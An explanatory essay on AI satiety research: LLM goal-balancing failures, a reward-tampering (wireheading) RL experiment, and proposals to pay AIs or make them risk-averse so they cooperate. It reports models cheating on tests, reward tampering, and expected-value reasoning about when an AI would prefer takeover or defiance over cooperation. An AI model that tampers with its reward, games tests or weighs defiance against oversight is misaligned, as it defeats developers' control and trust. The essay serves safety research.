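Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tested whether language models keep to balanced goals when simply told what the goals are. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the current amounts and the rewards for its last action, and replied with how much it would consume or harvest.

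| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent levels | Both models often pushed one level far above its target |
| Two harvests | Divide up to 10 units a step between two goods, each worth less as its total grew | Both models often harvested only one good |
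| Renewable food | Harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more remain | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

In one run with two resources, each with a target of 100, GPT-4o mini requested 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, then 25. It kept raising its request by 5, with a few interruptions, and by step 99 it was requesting 325. The second resource finished 10,978 units above its target. The first finished only 3 units above, and the model was still correcting it sensibly, requesting exactly 6 units when the level fell 6 short. In another run, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels for about 40 steps and then let one climb until it finished 227 units too high.

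In the task with two harvests, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run by taking 3 units of the first good and 7 of the second. It gradually shifted towards the first, reached 10 and 0 at step 11, and stayed there, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the value of another unit is inversely proportional to the total already harvested, one more unit of the second good would by then have been worth about seven times as much as one more of the first. Telling the models in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not prevent such failures. Given this hint, GPT-4o mini started one run at 5 and 5 but was harvesting only one good by step 6.

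#### How often did they fail?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish examples and make all their data available, but don't report failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend this choice in a post about the experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. They argue that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures start at different times and a model may favour one goal in one run and the other in the next. This is a good reason to show individual runs, but they could still report how many failed. Readers learn that the failures were frequent, that the models usually didn't recover, and that some runs succeeded to the end.

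#### Greed or habit?

The models may have learned during training that more reward is always better, and fallen back on this when a task became confusing. The instruction to aim for the best rewards may have encouraged this, even though the rewards fell when a level rose above its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that developers may add up different training rewards in a way that doesn't favour balance.

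Another of their suggestions fits the clearest examples better. A language model predicts what text comes next, so after many steps it may continue the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following its instructions. This would explain why GPT-4o mini asked for 15, 20, 25 and so on, since a greedy agent would have no reason to add exactly 5 each time. It would also explain why both harvesting runs shifted mostly one unit at a time until they reached the limit. It fits less well with the run that ended 227 units too high, where the model's requests rose and fell irregularly.

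*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes earlier tests in a simulated stock market that also pointed to pattern-matching as the main reason agents strayed from their goals. But imitation doesn't easily explain why the models handled a single target well, and the abstract of *BioBlue* leaves this question open. Researchers could test whether the model was imitating itself by showing it only the current levels, since the tasks don't strictly require its previous answers. If it was, the runaway requests should largely disappear. Researchers should also repeat the tests on current models, which may do much better.

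### A satisfaction signal the agent can reset

Developers had trained those language models for other purposes. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents from scratch on a reward with a fixed total, and gave some of them a way to satisfy their needs without doing anything useful. Taking that shortcut is a form of reward tampering, or wireheading, in which an agent changes its reward signal, or the inputs to it, instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

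In the main task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, with slower runs earning slightly less. It also had needs to explore, pick things up and open doors. Each started at 0.5 and grew at every step up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view slightly lowered the need to explore, while picking up an object or opening a door fully met the corresponding need.

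The agent's drive was the sum of its three squared needs. As in the drive-reduction model, its extra reward was the amount by which the drive fell. The drive started at 0.75, so the needs could provide at most 0.75 in reward per episode. Some agents had an additional action that set all three needs to zero. This didn't raise the maximum, because the drive could reach zero without it.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected. An optional step called advantage normalisation rescales the differences between actual and expected results so that they have the same spread in every batch of experience. Each run lasted 2 million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

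| Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In a second task, with a locked door and a ball to pick up, none of the 20 agents with the reset succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

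The trained agents earned only about 0.7 points, less than they would have earned by solving the task. An agent that fails can earn at most the 0.75 points its needs provide. Metoyer calculated that on each of 200 layouts of the main task, a successful agent that used one or two resets could earn at least 1.46 points, even after discounting later rewards. The best strategy was therefore to press the reset once or twice and then go to the goal.

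The trained agents did not press the reset constantly either. They pressed it on only 6 to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when needs grew faster. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. The rest of the time, the trained agents wandered almost at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

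#### Why the cap did not protect learning

A cap limits what an agent can gain by exploiting a reward, so it affects which strategy is best. Whether the agent finds that strategy depends on what it experiences while it is still acting mostly at random.

Without the reset, the needs guided the agent towards the goal. Picking up the key reduced the drive by at least 0.25, because the need started at 0.5 and grew. When the reset is available, an agent acting at random presses it about once every seven steps. In that time, a need that grows by 1/160 per step rises from zero to only about 0.044, so picking up the key reduces the drive by about 0.002. This makes the reward for the key about 130 times smaller, which gives the agent little to learn from.

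This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that has lost all guidance from its needs should do about as well as one that never had any. With normalisation on, agents that learned only from the task reward solved the main task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset solved it in 1 of 20. On the second task, they succeeded in 20 runs and 0 runs respectively. The resettable signal must therefore have interfered with learning from the goal itself.

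Metoyer's explanation is that the reset gives constant, immediate relief, while an agent acting at random seldom reaches the goal. An agent that presses at random already collects nearly all the reward its needs can provide, so it mainly learns when to press. Normalisation may make this worse, because the frequent relief sets the scale against which the algorithm measures a rare success. In the main task, nearly every agent with the reset reached the goal by chance early on, typically within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had first partly learned how to get there, so most failed to learn the task rather than learning it and then giving it up.

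Metoyer did not test this explanation. Agents with the reset also failed when normalisation was off, but in the main task, agents that learned only from the task reward failed too. That comparison therefore can't show whether normalisation caused the failures. All the agents used the same setting for how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, and a different setting might have let them settle on the goal.

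#### Charging for the reset

Charging the agent for each press solved the problem in the main task.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

The rate at which the needs grow may explain why a penalty of 0.1 points per press was enough and 0.01 was not. If nothing else relieves the three needs after a press, a second press brings more than 0.01 points of relief once about 10 steps have passed, but more than 0.1 points only after about 30. With the larger penalty, frequent pressing loses points, so an agent can't keep itself satisfied just by acting at random. Agents with the 0.1-point penalty still learned more slowly than agents with no reset.

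Metoyer had recorded a prediction that agents penalized 0.1 for pressing would keep pressing, and that only about 3 of 20 would succeed. The prediction was wrong, which makes the result more convincing, because he was not looking for evidence that a modest penalty would work. But the designer of this experiment knew exactly which action to penalize. In a more complicated system, an agent might satisfy itself in a way nobody had thought to penalize.

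#### Needs that return too fast

Even without a reset, needs can distract an agent from its task. In the main task, some agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. With normalisation on, none of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. This lost them points because it kept one need low while the other two stayed close to their maximum. Agents in the second task also collected the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them later stopped.

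This resembles the behaviour of the language models that served one goal and neglected the other. In both experiments the rewards favoured balance, but some agents still settled into a lopsided routine. A squared penalty gives an agent a reason to balance its needs, but the agent still has to learn how.

### Dissatisfaction as a teacher

People's standards rise as their lives improve, which can leave them dissatisfied. In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, a similar dissatisfaction helped agents explore. But a signal that helps an agent learn may be a poor description of what its designer wants.

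Suppose an AI runs a vaccine factory, and its final goal is to beat the previous day's output, with one point for each extra dose. If the factory makes 1,000 doses every day, the AI scores 0 every day, however many people the doses protect. It can score 1 point a day by making one more dose each day than the day before, so no output is ever enough. It could also erase the record of the previous day's output and score 1,000 points a day without making any extra vaccine.

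A designer can avoid this by using a moving standard only during training. The final goal would then be a fixed number of doses, and the designer would judge the finished agent by whether it produced them. But an agent that learned by trying to do better might keep the habit after training, just as a person raised to compete may go on competing after there is nothing left to win. To check for this, designers would have to let the agent reach its target and watch what it does with spare time and resources.

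If the first view of the evidence on body fat is right, animals have a weak urge to stop because a moderate surplus did their ancestors little harm. The designer of an artificial agent may face the opposite balance of risks. An agent that makes 95 paperclips instead of 100 causes a small inconvenience, while one that takes over a factory to be sure of the last five could do serious damage. By the logic of error management, the designer should make the agent err toward stopping too early.

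### When agents carry on past their task

Training an agent to finish tasks could make it keep working after it has done what its user wanted, which may look like greed. If developers reward an agent for passing a test, it may learn to keep trying until the test passes, even after the user would have been content to stop. An appetite, by contrast, would fade after success and then return, so the agent would start looking for more of the same without a new request.

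*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a 2026 Anthropic study that Pihlakas and colleagues cite, identified a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation. When the model repeatedly failed software tests, this pattern helped cause it to cheat. The pattern resembled a drive such as hunger in that it pushed the model to act while a goal was unmet. But the model hadn't finished its task, so the result doesn't show that it would have wanted more afterwards, and is better evidence of pressure to finish than of appetite.

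GPT-4o mini's requests for ever more of a resource don't show an appetite either. Hunger normally rises with a shortage or a tempting cue, but these requests grew as the surplus grew, and they followed the model's own previous requests most closely. Researchers could test for an appetite directly by giving an agent a task, confirming clearly that it has succeeded, and leaving its tools switched on. An agent trained only to finish should stop there, though it might continue if the confirmation were ambiguous. An agent with an appetite should eventually start again, and sooner if it had gone longer without success.

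## Using an AI system's limited wants to secure its cooperation

An AI that lacks a general stopping point may still have particular wants that are easy to meet. Here, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it tends to choose whatever brings that thing about. If an AI learned during training to care about high scores, it might have little reason to cheat once its developers gave it high scores. In March 2026, AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* that developers should consider meeting such unintended wants as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously.

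### The comparison with hunger

Evolution made people care a great deal about food for reasons unrelated to morality, yet a well-fed person can still be decent. Almost anyone would probably lie or steal if they had to do so to eat, so stable societies give people honest ways to get food. Mallen thinks developers who refuse to meet an AI's easily satisfied wants may put it in the same position as a person who must steal to eat.

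He also considers a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer eagerly while the trainer controls the food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less obedient. AI safety research resembles the second case because the research is hard for people to check. An AI that cares about its score may produce work that only looks good. If the AI already had the score, any real tendency to help would have more influence on what it did.

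Punishment may not solve this. Mallen discusses a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which developers penalise every trick they catch. Training then favours tricks they can't catch, and the AI eventually seizes control to secure its rewards.

### Finding the right payment

To find out what an AI would accept, developers first choose a real task and a neutral outcome, such as an average score, which the AI will get if they catch it misbehaving. They then offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever the AI wants most that is easy to provide and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. They adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, and repeat the test on other kinds of task. Once the AI is in use, they give it the reward after every task unless they catch it undermining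 their control.

Giving an AI what it wants can take very little effort. If an AI wanted a training update based on a perfect score, developers could compute the update and never use the resulting model.

Suppose the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and the best cheap outcome is worth 1. Without the bonus, the payment is worth 0.99. If the AI is 90% sure that its developers will pay, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Defiance is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it is the better option for the AI only if its chance of success is above about 89%.

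| AI's confidence that developers will pay | Defiance appeals above (payment worth 99% of the best cheap outcome) | Defiance appeals above (payment worth 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 89% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

Once the payment is generous, the AI's trust that it will be paid matters more than the size of the payment. Raising the payment from 99% to 100% of the best outcome would move the threshold only from 89% to 90%, while raising the AI's confidence from 90% to 99% would move it from 89% to 98%.

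The test works only for wants that developers can meet separately on each task. If an AI wanted them to store its program permanently, they couldn't honestly store it in one experiment and delete it in the next. Other wants are risky to satisfy, such as a want to disable monitoring or to influence the models a company actually uses. Mallen would satisfy an AI's wants only if doing so didn't make its unintended aims more ambitious or its work much less useful.

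### How the payments could fail

The 89% threshold assumes that defiance brings the AI nothing beyond the easily granted outcome. If the AI also has a hidden goal that a takeover would achieve, worth 10 on the same scale, then success is worth 11 and the AI would prefer defiance at any chance of success above about 8%.

Meeting an AI's small wants could also give its large ones more influence over its behaviour. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy wants are met, the ambitious part determines nearly everything else the AI does, although developers could still withhold what they give it. Rulers face the same problem when they feed their opponents, who then have more time to organise a rebellion. So developers would need evidence that nearly all of an AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to get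 than evidence that some of them are.

An AI may also disbelieve the promise, since developers control most of what it sees and could be testing it. Mallen therefore wants developers to keep every promise, including those they make during experiments. Even a trusted promise won't restrain a far more powerful AI that is nearly certain its rebellion would succeed, and Mallen doesn't offer his proposal as a solution for such systems. A weaker AI that overestimated its chances might also rebel.

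Commenters on Mallen's drafts disagreed most about effort. An AI that keeps trying after its code has failed a test ten times may do so for the score, and might give up sooner if it already had most of the score. More training could restore the effort, but Mallen worries that it would cause something like hedonic adaptation, so that rewards developers can easily provide would no longer satisfy the AI. The small agents that could reset their own needs rarely learned their task, which shows that easy satisfaction can interfere with training. Under Mallen's proposal, though, developers would mostly give the rewards after training, and they could measure any loss of effort before relying on them.

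#### An informal trial

Mallen tried the idea in two conversations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He pasted in a draft of his essay, asked a history question, and offered the model a choice. It could have $50 donated to a charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or take a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation, it chose the donation but denied having lasting preferences of its own. In the other, it declined to choose. Mallen donated the $55.

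This evidence is anecdotal, and Mallen himself treats it cautiously. In the first conversation, he accidentally set up the choice so that the donation was at least as good as the alternative, whatever the model wanted. The essay also revealed what he was looking for, and a summary of the model's reasoning in the second conversation included a denial that it was secretly seeking reward. The model's denials might be accurate, or it might have learned that such wants are unwelcome.

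### Making large gains matter less

Mallen's method depends on the wants an AI happens to have. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose shaping those wants in advance by training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

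This choice follows if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Their main example uses the formula

value = 1 − e^(−0.01 × dollars)

| Dollars | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.330 |
| 100 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 0.865 |
| 400 | 0.982 |
| 800 | 0.9997 |

The sure $40 has a value of 0.330. A 50% chance of $100 has a value of 0.316, which is half the 0.632 value of a sure $100, so the AI takes the $40. It would gamble if the sure amount were only $37, because the gamble is worth about $38 to it.

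The value the AI places on its gains never exceeds 1, however large they are. Suppose it thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, failure would leave it with nothing, and its developers are only 51% likely to pay what they promise. To match the takeover, the promised payment needs a value of 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, which takes about $394. A wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much to an AI that discounts later income by 10% a year. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe's resources, even if it fully trusted the promise.

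If the AI were 90% confident of payment, $81 would be enough. But no sum is enough once it thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay. Like Mallen's proposal, this one can restrain only AIs whose takeover attempts would have a real chance of failing.

#### Why this is not satiety

An AI with a satiable preference would gain nothing from more resources after a certain point. A risk-averse AI is reluctant to risk what it has, because each additional dollar is worth less to it than the last, but it always prefers more. With $1,000, it would still take another dollar if the dollar were free and safe, and it would take over the world if success were certain.

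Under this formula, the AI makes the same choices between gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million, a property economists call constant absolute risk aversion. A full animal, by contrast, turns down food it would have taken when hungry. Thornley and MacAskill chose the formula partly because it keeps the AI from becoming bolder as it gets richer.

Thornley and MacAskill also deny that an AI must work less hard for each extra dollar because it values that dollar less. The formula describes choices between gambles, and an AI could follow it while working equally hard for its first dollar and its thousandth. People do tend to work less for an extra dollar when they are rich, but they also dislike effort, and Thornley and MacAskill think developers can probably avoid training AIs to share that dislike.

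Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. The AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of accepting a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates under the example formula, where the constant is 0.01, but it would steal if the constant were above about 0.07. Lowering the constant to 0.000001 would make the AI hardly avoid risk in gambles of $1,000, but preventing the takeover would then require about $3.94 million. Thornley and MacAskill think paying that much might still be affordable if the system did extremely valuable work.

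### Training an AI to avoid risk

Some of Thornley and MacAskill's training methods are ordinary. Developers could describe the AI as risk-averse in the documents that set out its intended character, reward risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions, or adjust its internal activity directly.

Two newer methods involve real payments. In the first, Resource Lottery Training, the AI chooses between gambles such as a sure $4 and an even chance of $10. Developers reward the choice that fits the formula, run the gamble, and let the AI spend its winnings, after checking that the purchase is safe. The second, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, adds payments to ordinary training. It sets them so that an AI with the desired attitude to risk would get the most expected value by earning the highest expected score. If scores run from 0 to just below 1, one rule that does this is

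payment = −100 × ln(1 − score)

The AI would then earn about $69 for a score of 0.5 and about $230 for a score of 0.9. Developers wouldn't need to know how much money the AI already had, because its wealth doesn't affect its choices.

#### What the first experiments found

Developers can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over, so caution that it learns with small sums would have to carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small language models on low-stakes gambles and then offering them gambles with astronomically large stakes. Before training, their main model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples of risk-averse answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised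 it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity raised it to 39%.

This is a large change, but a model that takes the wrong option in three cases out of ten isn't a reliable failsafe. The gambles were also hypothetical, so the results can't show what an AI would do if it thought it could really take over.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried teaching a general character instead. They gave one copy of a model a first-person description of a risk-averse agent, then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond to open-ended decisions more like the first. They then changed the form of the test, for example by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely". On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly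 on gambles. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

The training had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down good gambles in every test close to the break-even point. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could weaken any agreement that relies on later payment.

Current AIs are somewhat risk-averse, but far less than the example formula requires. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for a guaranteed amount at the lowest stakes, and roughly 15% when the stakes reached $10 million. An AI that followed the example formula would trade a 50% chance of $10 million for a guaranteed payment of about $69.

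### Objections to risk-averse AIs

One objection is that developers who can't reliably train an AI to have good goals may also fail to make it risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is much easier to reward correctly. A trainer can use a formula to calculate which of two gambles a risk-averse AI should choose, but can't easily tell whether millions of lines of code do what someone asked. They also note that GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples, so an AI could learn risk aversion early, before it was able to deceive its trainers. They admit that the method would fail if an AI was already ambitious and deceptive and faked risk aversion during training. The main uncertainty is still whether an AI that is cautious about small sums would stay cautious when it had a real chance of gaining power.

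#### Bribes and threats

If 10 cents a day can buy an AI's cooperation, an outsider might buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such an AI cares far more about whether a payment will arrive than about how large it is. It would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the entire universe from an outsider. The AI also has reason to consider the developers' offer more reliable, because the outsider's might be a test and developers can build up a record of paying.

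Threats are harder to answer, because the formula has an upper limit on value but no lower limit. Gaining $1,000 adds at most 1 to the value, while losing $1,000 and ending up in debt could subtract about 22,000. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. It would give up an almost certain and unlimited supply of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Anyone who could credibly threaten to make red paperclips would have great power over the AI.

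They discuss a related worry, that the AI would take over to prevent such a disaster. They answer that a payment also makes the disaster less bad. If the AI spent $394 on 394 blue paperclips, the 2,000 red ones would do about 98% less harm by its own measure. It would therefore prefer a more reliable payment to a less reliable takeover. This is a good reply, but someone could still gain power over the AI by threatening to cause the disaster unless it obeys.

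#### Usefulness

A very cautious AI might make a poor investor or scientist. Thornley and MacAskill want an AI to be cautious only about its own resources. They compare it to a hedge fund trader, who may avoid risk with personal savings but take more risk with the fund's money, because the fund designs the trader's bonus to encourage that.

The evidence so far suggests the two may be hard to keep apart. In the tests by Dhoot and colleagues, risk aversion spread weakly to decisions about a user's money. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025) studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty also made them more risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, who wrote the paper, warn that this can discourage worthwhile risks. Neither study used the kind of bonus the hedge fund comparison relies on.

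Critics also point out that developers can pay for good work only if they can recognise it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for safety research later, once people can judge it. In their example, an AI that would have accepted $394 now would need about $633 in five years. Delayed payment works only if the AI values later rewards, so the side effect on immediate rewards matters.

#### Losing an early warning

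An AI that avoids risk might wait until a takeover was almost sure to succeed. In online discussion of the proposal, one critic argued that a bolder AI could be safer overall, because it might attempt a takeover too early and fail. Its developers would then have striking evidence of the danger, and could study the AI and persuade governments to act.

Thornley replied that a bold AI would probably attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, which is a large risk to take for evidence. A risk-averse AI could reveal its goals more safely. Developers could give it control of $1,000 and instruct it to donate the money. If it bought paperclips instead, they would know that it had goals of its own. The critic still thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a laboratory result, and that a cautious AI might avoid such offers altogether.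 But he also leaned towards preferring risk-averse AIs, perhaps with some bolder ones for experiments.

Mallen's proposal has a similar disadvantage, because satisfied AIs would give researchers fewer natural examples of misbehaviour to study. Mallen accepts this but doesn't think it justifies leaving AIs unsatisfied.

### How far the comparison with hunger holds

Either proposal could work even if the AI's satiety lasted only hours, as human satiety does, because developers can satisfy the AI's wants after every task or every day, much as people eat several meals. But developers would have to keep doing this indefinitely, and an AI that has cooperated for years may have a reason to rebel on the day it expects them to stop.

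Rising standards threaten an AI's cooperation more than brief satisfaction does. If the AI's response to a payment merely faded, as an employee's excitement on payday does, it could still cooperate to avoid losing the payment. It would have less reason to cooperate if it came to want more. Suppose the cheap outcome it most wants became twice as valuable to it, while the value of the payment stayed the same. If it was 90% sure of being paid, it would then prefer defiance when the chance of success was above 45%, instead of above 89%. Developers could raise the payment, but only while the new want was still cheap to satisfy.

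Food also satisfies hunger without satisfying other desires, and someone with plenty to eat may start to compete for status. This part of the comparison supports Mallen's warning about ambitious goals. Likewise, a successful test with one kind of payment can't establish that an AI has no other unmet wants.

People usually have to eat to feel full, but an AI might learn to satisfy itself by tampering with its reward. Like the dog beside the spilled food, it would then have little reason to work for what its developers offer. Mallen's scheme therefore requires developers to control the supply of reward, or at least to make honest work the easier way to get it.

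Researchers could measure whether an AI's wants return stronger by repeating Mallen's test on the same system after it had received hundreds of payments. If the AI still accepted the original payment, its want would be no more prone to grow than hunger. If it held out for more each time, the want would be more like the desire for rank. The system would need some memory of earlier payments, or further training between tests, because otherwise each test would repeat the first.
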